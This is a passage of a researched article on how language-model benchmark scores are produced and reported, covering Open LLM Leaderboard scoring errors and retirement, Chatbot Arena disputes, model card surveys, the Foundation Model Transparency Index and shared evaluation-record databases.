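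Rescaling also changes how much each test counts. An extra raw point adds 1.33 rescaled points on GPQA, 1.11 on MMLU-Pro and 1 on MATH. Under the formula, this weight depends only on the number of answer options, not on how well models do. Alina Lozovskaia, one of the maintainers, instead says in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that rescaling gives more weight to tests on which models are close to guessing.

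The 10% guessing baseline for MMLU-Pro was an approximation. In the discussion *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options, so guessing earns more than 10%. Llama-2-7B's score would drop only to 9.4 if all of those questions had nine options, but to 5.4 if they all had three. The maintainers agreed and invited ekurtic to help correct it, but the normalization code was private at the time, and they later closed the discussion for inactivity.

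### Users who tried to get the same numbers

When asked, the maintainers named the version of lm-evaluation-harness they used, which should let anyone repeat their results. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, the user win7785 reported running LLaMA-7B with that version and getting 35.6% on MMLU, where the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. The maintainers replied that they were already looking into a small discrepancy for Llama models.

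The second edition had a different problem, which was that the steps between lm-eval's output and the published scores were hard to reconstruct. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, schnell18, a researcher working on model compression, tried to calculate the six published scores for Llama-2-7B from the leaderboard's own raw results, but only two matched.

| Test | Leaderboard | User's calculation | Likely reason for the gap |
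|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.19 | 18.48 | The leaderboard averaged two metrics |
| BBH | 10.35 | 10.35 | – |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.21 | 1.33 | The user gave seven topics equal weight |
| GPQA | 2.24 | 1.84 | Probably also a matter of weighting |
| MuSR | 3.76 | 3.76 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.57 | 18.61 | The user had not rescaled the raw score |

Another user worked out by trial that the IFEval score is the mean of two figures in the raw file. These are 18.48% for prompts on which the model followed every instruction and 31.89% for single instructions, which average to 25.19%. The MATH figure fits 16 correct answers out of 1,324, or 1.21%, while the user's program weighted the seven topics equally, regardless of size. These differences arise after the model has been run, so two people with the same file of results could publish different scores for the same test.

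In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran one of Nvidia's AceMath models with the newest lm-eval and couldn't reach the published MATH score either. Nobody in the thread found the cause. The user's command did not turn on the chat template, which may explain some of the gap. The output also lists four solved examples per prompt, although Hugging Face describes the test as 5-shot.

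### Correct answers that the program rejected

The leaderboard's largest correction, in February 2025, concerned the same test, also called MATH-Hard. To get a point, a model had to end its response with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The program extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression with the software library SymPy, and compared it with the correct answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at every step.

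Many models ended their responses in their own words, such as "So it's 1/9", instead of using the required sentence, and the program found no answer. It also missed answers in a box, the usual way to mark a final result in mathematical typesetting. Even when a model used the required sentence, the conversion could still fail. The program could not read intervals, matrices or "100%", and it turned the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 into 0. When comparing answers, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

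The maintainers noticed the problem because Alibaba's Qwen models scored far below what Alibaba had reported, a gap that one user says he had pointed out to them earlier. They replaced the marking code with Math-Verify, which Hugging Face had released three weeks before, and re-scored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. Hugging Face reported that the average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 more of the test's 1,324 problems solved per model.

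The effects were very uneven across models and topics. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores nearly tripled because these models usually put their answers in a box. In algebra, where answers are often sets of several solutions, the average gain was 8.27 points, and in the most extreme cases a model gained almost 90 points on one algebra topic. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking.

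In the overall ranking, the top four models kept their places, but many others moved by 200 places or more. MATH-Hard was one of six tests, so a model that gained 15 points on it gained 2.5 in the overall average. A gain of that size can move a model many places because the table held 3,751 models. If their averages were spread evenly over 50 points, there would be about 75 models to each point, and a gain of 2.5 would lift a model past nearly 190 others.

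The leaderboard had tested every model under the same rules for eight months, but the ranking was still wrong because the rules lowered some model families' scores far more than others'. The errors also affected what people believed about training. In June 2024 Hugging Face observed that chat models sometimes did much worse on MATH than the base models they came from, and suggested that chat training could damage mathematical ability by making models too wordy. After the correction, a simpler explanation for at least some of these cases is that the chat models solved the problems but didn't phrase their answers as the rules required.

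Math-Verify involves judgement too. Whether 0.333333 should count as 1/3 is a decision that a strict examiner might make the other way.

### Tuning for the ranking, and whether it made models useless

Fourrier said in the interview that start-ups sometimes wrote to thank the leaderboard team because their rank had brought them a funding round. Developers therefore had a strong reason to train for the test, and the code and most of the questions were public. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers adjusted their models to the separators in the leaderboard's prompts. Others put their models through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging, which combines the weights of several models into one.

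Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized the leaderboard for this in 2023. He wrote that it was tricking the open-source movement into making "a bunch of models that are useless for real usage". He added that people trained models on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announced that they had matched GPT-4. He thought Hugging Face should either take the leaderboard down or use much better tests.

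Nathan Lambert, who had helped build the leaderboard, answered him in the Interconnects article *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. Lambert granted that the tests were imperfect but doubted that they misled anyone who mattered. He said companies used the list to find models they had never heard of, then tried them out. The more practical companies looked for base models to fine-tune and ignored the noisy competition among fine-tuned versions. He added that all the evaluation data were public and that users policed the list, even plotting MMLU scores against model size to find suspicious outliers.

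The November 2023 update partly supports both men. When the maintainers added three tests, base models kept their order, so a company that used the leaderboard as Lambert describes would have been fairly safe. The larger fine-tuned models, which Patel was complaining about, changed places. The June 2024 edition moved some models by up to 50 places, which Latent Space's hosts attributed mostly to overfitting and contamination. That is plausible, but the new edition also changed the subjects, the averaging and the prompts, and any of these changes could move a model that nobody had tuned. At the time there was no established method to detect contamination, as Lozovskaia told InfoQ.

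The leaderboard's history shows that a single mistake in a shared harness can distort thousands of scores at once, and that people can find and correct it if the outputs are public. The faults in DROP and MATH-Hard came to light because outsiders could read the prompts, the answers and most of the marking code. A company's internal test program could have the same faults for years without anyone noticing, so the case doesn't show that shared software contains more errors than private code. It also doesn't show how much harm the ranking did, because nobody knows which models people would have built without it.

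### Retirement in March 2025

On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw, a member of Hugging Face's staff, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". burtenshaw's only stated reason was that the work should not depend on one company. Many groups now ran their own leaderboards for particular kinds of model, such as those that process images or work as agents, and sharing the work this way seemed more sustainable.

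Some users disagreed. One replied that the remaining leaderboards mostly listed large providers' models, so small developers had nowhere to compare their own. Another small developer, Quazim0t0, thanked the team for the incentive to make better models, recalled reaching 112th place, and asked whether anyone knew how to test models privately. Hugging Face kept the old results online, and in 2026 it began collecting scores again, through Community Evals.

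### Chatbot Arena, where people vote

The first replacement on burtenshaw's list was Chatbot Arena. Its visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The arena uses no answer key or extraction rule, so the failures of DROP and MATH-Hard can't occur. But nobody can repeat the test. Fourrier also called such arenas "sociological experiments" because they measure what people like, which may be a confident or flattering answer rather than a correct one.

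In April 2025 Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the Arena, though the Llama 4 Maverick that people could download was a different model. The Arena's operators said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entered model was customized to please human voters. They added the released model to the ranking and published more than 2,000 of the contests.

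Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 variants privately in the Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argue that a developer who can do this publishes only the best result. To demonstrate the effect, they entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete in the Arena.

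LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025. They also said that the two ratings for the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the researchers had arbitrarily picked the spread that produced the simulated gains. By their estimate, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage fades as people vote on the released model. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

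The objection stands even though the margins overlap, because a developer with many entries can exploit chance. The identical copies had margins of roughly 21 points either way. If someone entered 27 identical models with that margin, the highest-rated would on average come out about 21 points too high. New votes would remove this error, as LMArena says, but not the advantage of picking the variant voters really do prefer, which the operators regard as a legitimate use of the Arena. Such a rating is informative to readers of an open model's card only if the developer releases the variant that earned it, and with Maverick, Meta had released a different one.

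## What released model cards say

Hugging Face stopped testing submitted models in March 2025, so a reader who wants to know how an open model scored now depends mainly on what its developer has published, usually in the model card. Some researchers have used programs to count which fields of these cards are filled in across tens of thousands of models, while others have read a small number of cards closely. Their figures for the same kind of information can differ by as much as 90 percentage points, so it matters how each survey was done.

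### How many models have a card, and how long it is

The largest count of model cards comes from Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), who collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and the full text of every card for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They found cards for 1,247,149 of the models, or 67%. The median card had about 238 words. The average was higher, at 436 words, because a few cards are very long. The longest had about 2.8 million words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

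These figures weight every upload equally, whether it is a student's first experiment or a model that a large company worked on for a year. Many uploads are modified versions of another model. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants on the site over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five through further training and 13 through compression. Laufer and colleagues traced such lines of descent and found that cards become shorter from one generation to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

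A short card may be enough if it links to the original model's card, which describes the design and the first stage of training. But the original card can't cover what data the second developer added or how the new model scored. Other developers copy too much from the original card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, note that the card of a compressed model often combines the original card's text with a description of the compression. Any test scores in the copied text are for the uncompressed model.

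Popular models have longer cards. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with the 2.67 million models that were public on 28 February 2026. They kept those that were at least 180 days old, took up at least 300 megabytes and had at least two likes from users. The last condition cut the number from 967,002 to 66,909, so more than nine in ten of the models that were old and large enough had fewer than two likes.

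Wu and colleagues then compared the cards of the top 10% of models by monthly downloads with those of the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. When models were ranked by likes instead, the medians were 483 and 240. Popular cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. However, card lengths in the two groups overlap a good deal. Based on the reported effect size for downloads, a random card from the popular group would be longer than a random card from the other group about 65% of the time.

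Wu and colleagues do not claim that writing more makes a model popular. A company that expects many users has more reason to write a good card and more staff to do it. Most of the best-known models do not have long cards. Toma and colleagues found that 993 of the top 1,000 models by likes and downloads had a card. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words outside the code examples, which is roughly the two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

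### Which topics the cards cover

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for models of different types and sizes. For each of 11 topics, they recorded whether the card gave details, only mentioned the topic or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered bias, but often superficially. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning ways to explain why the model produces a particular output.

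In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn largely from AI ethics guidelines. They chose five cards that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending in early 2025. All ten cards explained the data, process and results in some way, but they rarely described how the developer secured the model against attack or protected the privacy of people in the data. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the five for trending models.

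Neither study required much detail about test results. Under Mamirov and colleagues' definition, a card could count as detailed if it had a table of benchmark names and percentages, even if it omitted the number of examples in the prompt, the answer format and the software. So although over 90% of cards were found to cover evaluation, it is possible that very few give enough information to repeat a test.

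*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest survey of individual fields. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. From a snapshot of 2.9 million models, Erfan and colleagues kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran a program from the security organization OWASP on each one. The program reads the model's metadata, card and configuration files and fills in as much of the list as it can.

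| Information | Share of models for which the program found it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metric | 0% |

### Why automatic counts miss what the prose says

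The last two rows can't accurately describe the cards. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 cards, while the program found none in nearly 98,000. For intended use, Wu and colleagues looked more closely at 18 popular cards and found text on this, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, for instance, has sections on intended use, misuse and limitations. Wu and colleagues' automatic features had missed this text because they measured only things like a card's length and number of links. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the program extracts information may affect which fields appear.

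Developers record the licence in a fixed metadata field where a program can find it, which probably helps explain why it is near the top of the table. Most other topics have no agreed place or name. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. A program that searches for the heading "Intended Use" will miss this information in a card that puts it under "Who is this for?", or in one that begins "We made this model to summarize court records".

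Automatic counts can also overstate how complete model cards are. The description field contained text for 99.99% of the models, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than a placeholder.

The program's overall score is even harder to interpret. Models averaged 54.3 out of 100, which the study calls moderately complete. But 20 of those points are for technical items that every list has, such as its own serial number and format version. A model with the lowest result found in each of the five categories would get 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points. A 5% penalty for missing fields reduces this to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. The highest was 68.7, so the average is only about a third of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

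Comparisons within the study are more reliable, because the program had the same weaknesses for every model. It found limitations described for 49% of models with a link to a paper and a named dataset, and for 7% of models with neither. Some of this gap may exist only because developers who write papers also use more conventional headings, but that probably doesn't explain all of it, given the gap's size.

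### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers

A much smaller but more detailed survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. Of these, 34 are about what went into the model, such as data, labour and computation. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 are about what happens once people use it. A company gets the point no matter where it published the information, so the score covers technical reports and websites as well as model cards.

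The researchers asked 23 companies to each submit a report on their flagship model as of May 2025, and seven did. For six others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers collected the public information themselves. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and this step raised the average score by almost 10 points. For some questions, a company can earn a point by saying it lacks the information and naming who has it, so a high score does not mean that every fact is public.

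For the six companies that had not submitted reports, the researchers built an AI agent to search for information alongside them. On average, the agent missed something the team had found on 8 of the 100 questions, and found something the team had missed on 13. But on data and computation, it found extra information for at most one question per company and missed information for up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts usually sit in a few long documents that need careful reading, while facts about use and policies are scattered over many pages. The agent also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and people had to filter them out. Using a language model instead of a program that counts filled-in fields therefore helps, but it helps least with the information that model cards are meant to provide.

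The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter, and left only nine unchanged. There is still some evidence of a real decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy its model had taken to train, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

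### How open-weight developers fared

Five of the 13 flagship models were open-weight. The companies behind them averaged about 50 points, compared with about 35 for the eight with closed models. This lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, which scored 95 and 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more widely known, averaged 30, below the average for closed developers. The open-weight group had a lower median score, at 32 compared with 37.

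The answers to a few of the questions show what the five companies disclosed about training and testing:

| Model | Score | Size of training data | Computation of final training run | Code and prompts for capability tests | Overlap between training data and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.3 | 95 | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AI21 Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
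| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta Llama 4 | 31 | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | 26 | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

(Wan and colleagues give Meta's score as 28 in one place, but their averages fit 31.)

All five companies disclosed the size and architecture of their model, so where they also disclosed the amount of training data, a reader can estimate any missing computation figure with the usual formula. Jamba's computation cannot be estimated this way because its data size is missing. DeepSeek also disclosed its hardware and the length of its final run, which allows a second estimate.

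If a developer doesn't publish its prompts and scoring code, an outsider has to guess them from the scores, as Biderman and colleagues did for the Llama and Mistral models. Of 13 companies, 12 published capability test results, but only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data, so readers can't tell from these documents how much contamination may have raised the scores.

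Across all 13 companies, Wan and colleagues found the least information on training data. On average, companies satisfied 15% of the questions about its size, composition and availability, and eight companies satisfied none. Averages were also low for questions about where the data came from (31%) and about computation (26%). Only IBM and Writer, a company with a closed model, disclosed how much computation the final training run used. The companies whose models probably took the most computation, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least about it.

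IBM and Writer were also the only companies to say what their models had cost. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million spent on processing data and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pretraining run and post-training. The final pretraining run, which is what training estimates usually describe, was a fifth of the total. Writer spent $7 million to $8 million, about $6 million of it on computation. If other developers divide their budgets as differently as these two, the cost of the final run is a poor guide to a model's total cost.

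### What the Index leaves out

The Index covers one model per company. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Amazon were all scored on closed models, so their results do not apply to any open-weight models they have released. The Index also leaves out universities and non-profit organizations, including Ai2, whose Olmo models are among the most fully documented. Nvidia was one of seven companies that declined to take part.

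The Index's 100 questions also don't cover how developers obtain the scores they print for rival models. A developer may run the tests itself, as DeepSeek did for Llama 3.1 405B, or copy the results, as Meta did for PaLM and Chinchilla. It could therefore satisfy every question in the Index and still print a table that mixes scores from different test procedures.

The choice of questions can make the same company look open or secretive. In the same month as the Index, Mamirov and colleagues published scores for 50 models, based on a web search and a majority vote of three language models. They rated the documentation from xAI, Anthropic and Meta at about 80%. In the Index, xAI scored 14, Anthropic 46 and Meta 31. The two projects did not always cover the same model (Mamirov and colleagues discuss Grok 4.1, while the Index covers Grok 3), but most of the gap probably comes from their different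 questions. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 of their 100 points for safety tests and serious risks, which large developers often write about at length, and none for describing how customers use the model.

Safety documentation had large gaps. Each of the 50 models could earn four points for reporting tests of deceptive behaviour, and together they missed 148 of the 200 available. They also missed 124 of 200 points for tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, and 116 of 200 for tests of child safety.

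Mamirov and colleagues' list also has no item for the results of ordinary capability tests or for how a developer ran them. A card could get full marks without explaining where its MMLU score came from. A reader deciding how far to trust a benchmark figure therefore needs the answers to the relevant questions, not the total transparency score.

More recent releases also leave out information about their data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, mentions an exception outside this group, a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code.

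### Why developers withhold information

Wan and colleagues say companies don't disclose how they build their models mainly because of legal risk and competition. Several developers face lawsuits over copyrighted training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A public list of sources could help the next plaintiff. Companies that have spent heavily on computing infrastructure may also regard details of how they build models as an advantage over their rivals. Mamirov and colleagues add that good documentation takes a lot of work, because someone has to combine the engineers' knowledge of the model's performance, the safety team's knowledge of its risks and the communications staff's public text while the company is rushing to release the model.

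These are mostly the researchers' explanations. The companies that declined to take part in the Index gave plainer reasons. One said its team was too busy, another said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to other businesses.

The results contradict the last of these reasons. The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product, so they have reason to ask what is in it. IBM advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with others "trained on pirated data".

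IBM is also the main counterexample to the arguments that legal and competitive pressures prevent disclosure. It satisfied all 34 questions about data, computation and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's choices, since they all face similar pressures.

This shows that full disclosure is possible, but a company that spent $10 million on a model and earns its money from cautious business customers has less to lose from it than one that spent far more and competes to have the most capable model. DeepSeek is a better test of the competition argument because its models competed with the best available. It still published the parameter counts, number of training tokens and computing time for DeepSeek-V3, though it said much less about where the text came from.

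Legal risk is a good reason to withhold a list of data sources but a weak reason to withhold a token count, which does not identify any book. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba seem to agree, since they disclosed the size of their data but scored only 17% to 33% on questions about how they acquired it. Competition is a better reason to withhold a token count, because rivals can learn from it how long it was worth training a model of that size.

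Neither reason explains why developers withhold the prompts and settings for public benchmarks. Rivals already have the questions, and the way a model was asked about high school mathematics reveals almost nothing about how it was trained. A company may not want to release its whole internal test program, particularly if it contains private tests, but it could still list the settings for the public ones. More likely, developers leave them out because listing them takes work and brings no reward. Wan and colleagues point out that companies publish capability scores partly to market their products, and a score works as marketing with or without the prompt. They found that companies published less about risks, where results could expose them to lawsuits. Only four of the 13 companies both tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

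### Whether a language model could write the missing cards

Software might help if the work of writing model cards is a large part of the problem. Toma and colleagues tested two ways of using a language model to produce cards that follow Mitchell and colleagues' template, with added sections on usage and hardware requirements. One rearranges an existing card, and the other writes a new card from the developer's other published material, such as a paper and configuration files.

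They tested both tools on 48 models. They chose these from the top 1,000 on Hugging Face, keeping only models that had a long card in English and were not derived from another model, with one model per organization. For the first tool, they turned each original card into a checklist of facts, with a median of 69 per card, and looked for each fact in the rearranged version. The median rearranged card was missing 4.5% of the facts. Only 1.9% of the sections had text in the wrong place, and the tool rarely added made-up content.

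This would solve the problem of the 947 section names quite well. The tool also writes "Not available" wherever the original card doesn't cover a topic, so readers can see what the developer left out, which is easy to overlook in an ordinary card.

Writing a card from scratch is harder. The new cards were close in meaning to the originals, but only 26 of the 48 were entirely correct. The other 22 had a median of one section with a mistake. Some mistakes were guesses, and others were statements that the cited source did not support. The tool did worst in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. It also depended heavily on having a paper to work from, while configuration files made very little difference.

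The tool is therefore likely to do worst on the models that most need a card. Toma and colleagues chose models whose developers had already written at least 1,000 words about them. The third of Hugging Face models with no card probably have much less written about them. Even in a sample of much more popular models, Erfan and colleagues found a link to a paper for only 13.5%. An automatic card for a model with so little documentation would have to leave most sections empty or fill them with guesses. Guesses would be worse, because readers can't spot a wrong sentence the way they can spot an empty section.

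A tool of this kind can't supply facts that the developer has kept private. It can't work out the number of training tokens from a model's weights, or the prompt behind a score from a table of percentages. A developer who has this information could save work by correcting a first draft written by a language model. Test scores don't require even a draft if the developer uses lm-eval, because the run's settings can be saved in a file and uploaded next to the card.

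## What large collections of reported scores show

In February 2026, two projects began collecting test scores in a common format: Every Eval Ever, from a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, and Hugging Face's Community Evals. With many thousands of results in one place, researchers can count how often a score comes with the settings needed to repeat it, and how often two testers agree. These counts cover only the results that reached the collection, which do not always match what developers published.

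### One record for each test run

Every Eval Ever consists of the file format that Batzner and colleagues proposed and a public database of files in that format. Each record describes one run of one model and has five blocks of information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) prints an example record from April 2026, when the software company Writer used its own harness to test Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond.

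| Block | What it records | Writer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relation to the model's developer, and whether the score comes from a run or a published document | Writer, a third party |
| Model | The exact model and the service or program that ran it | Kimi K2 Thinking, run with SGLang |
| Generation settings | Temperature, output limit, stop sequences and similar settings | None listed |
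| Results | The score, the metric, its range, and whether higher is better | 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | The prompt, output and score for each question, in a separate file | None shown |

The score matches 167 correct answers out of 198. The results block gives the range and direction because a score of 0.31, for example, is good on a test of how often a model writes toxic text but poor on a programming test. But readers still can't tell from Writer's record which temperature Writer used.

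The format allows such gaps by design. Batzner and colleagues collected comments from about 150 researchers and kept a field only if some program or publication already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary, and they expected other testers to be able to supply it. Few fields are compulsory, because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing scores. As a result, users of the database have to filter out records that lack the information they need.

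The database also keeps records that contradict each other. It includes both MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B that caused the dispute in 2023, 63.7 from HELM and 48.8 from lm-eval, and each record lists the harness used. The maintainers do not decide which score is right. Nobody can edit a record after the maintainers accept it, so a correction is a new record with a link from the old one.

Testers rarely have to write these files by hand, because converters produce them from the logs of lm-eval, HELM and Inspect. The lm-eval converter reads the results file, which includes the program's version and each task's settings, and writes one record per task. It can add the individual answers if the tester logged them. HELM spreads the same information over several files, and if the file with the overall statistics is missing, the record may contain no scores. The Inspect converter also keeps the name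 and instructions of any language model used as a judge. Volunteers have written more converters for public rankings, including the second edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

The converters can also introduce errors. If an lm-eval log has no numeric score for an answer, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong, even though the project's general rule is to leave unknown values blank.

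### Where the results come from

On 4 May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results from 31 reporting formats, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is an overestimate, because the same model can appear under several spellings. Batzner and colleagues list "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with another 604.

About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Hugging Face is the second-largest source, with 27,444 results. There are exactly six for each of 4,574 models, so they are almost certainly scores from the six tests on its retired leaderboard. Most of the database therefore consists of results that others had already published, and relatively little comes from new test logs.

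The records are far from complete:

| Field | Share of records with the field filled in, averaged over 31 formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or Hugging Face location of the benchmark or source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of questions behind the margin of error | 30% |
| Service that ran the model (inference platform) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |
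| Number of parameters | 3% |
| Model's licence | 3% |

These averages give every format the same weight, however many results it has. Suppose one format has 900 results, none of which name the service, and another has 100 results that all do. The average over formats is 50%, but only 10% of the results name the service. In the real database, the average over formats is 27%, but only about 1% of all results name the service, because the largest sources leave it out.

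A field may be blank even though no one withheld information. Testers who run a model on their own machines are supposed to leave the service field blank and name the local program in another field. The parameter count has no field of its own and belongs under optional extra details. Anyone can calculate it for an open-weight model, so a missing count for such a model shows only that no contributor entered it.

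### What researchers can do with the records

Reusing old results saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating every run in the database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark, about 120 tokens per question, and a language model that marks the answers. With a very cheap model and no language model marking the answers, the estimate falls to about $4,100. Both figures exclude the extra cost of agent tests, which can use far more tokens.

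Comparing records from different sources can also show how the scaffold used to run a model affects its results, which a single score cannot. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on it with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. Claude Code cost less with both models, although it was less accurate with Opus 4.1.

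If the records include individual answers, researchers can estimate how hard each question is. Batzner and colleagues used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers. The puzzles in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing test, came out harder and more varied than the questions in GPQA Diamond. But the researchers fitted each test separately, using 46 models for Wordle Arena and 69 for GPQA Diamond, so the Wordle puzzles may look harder partly because weaker models attempted them.

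### How the Evaluation Cards study counted the gaps

Evaluation Cards is a website that combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Reuel and colleagues designed it after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing about a dozen evaluators and policy staff. On 4 June 2026 it covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. That was less than half the number of results in the database a month earlier.

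Before they could count anything, the researchers had to decide which names refer to the same thing. Their program ignores capital letters and punctuation, looks each name up in a list of known aliases, and removes certain endings. It also splits records that contain several scores. One HELM record for GPT-4o, for example, became five benchmark results and an average, which the program labels so that it does not count as a sixth benchmark. The study then measured four things:

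| Measure | How the researchers calculated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | Share of combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack a temperature or an output limit; agent tests also need the harness, the plan of steps and the limits | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Documentation | Share of 28 fields filled in for a benchmark | 10.7% at the median |
| Single source | Share of pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporting party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
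| Disagreement | Share of groups with scores from several organizations in which the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale | 51.9% of 181 |

**Missing settings.** The 96.5% figure covers only missing temperatures and output limits, so the other 3.5% of results may not be repeatable either. A tester would also need the prompt, the examples, the chat template and much else. Some of the results that fail this check may still be repeatable. Log-likelihood tests have no temperature, since the model writes nothing, but a blank still counts as a gap. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, anyone can find the settings in public task files, even if a contributor did not copy them into the record.

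All the agent results are missing the plan and the limits, two fields that closely match what Inspect saves in its logs. If a leaderboard states a limit of 250 turns on its web page, someone has to copy it into the right field before the program can count it.

**Documentation.** The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, or three of 28. This figure mostly reflects which benchmarks have a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a program that writes descriptions from papers and dataset pages. Among the benchmarks with scores for GPT-5, those with such a description averaged 93% and the rest 11%. Only 211 of all 635 benchmarks had one, so the median falls among those without, however thorough their own papers are.

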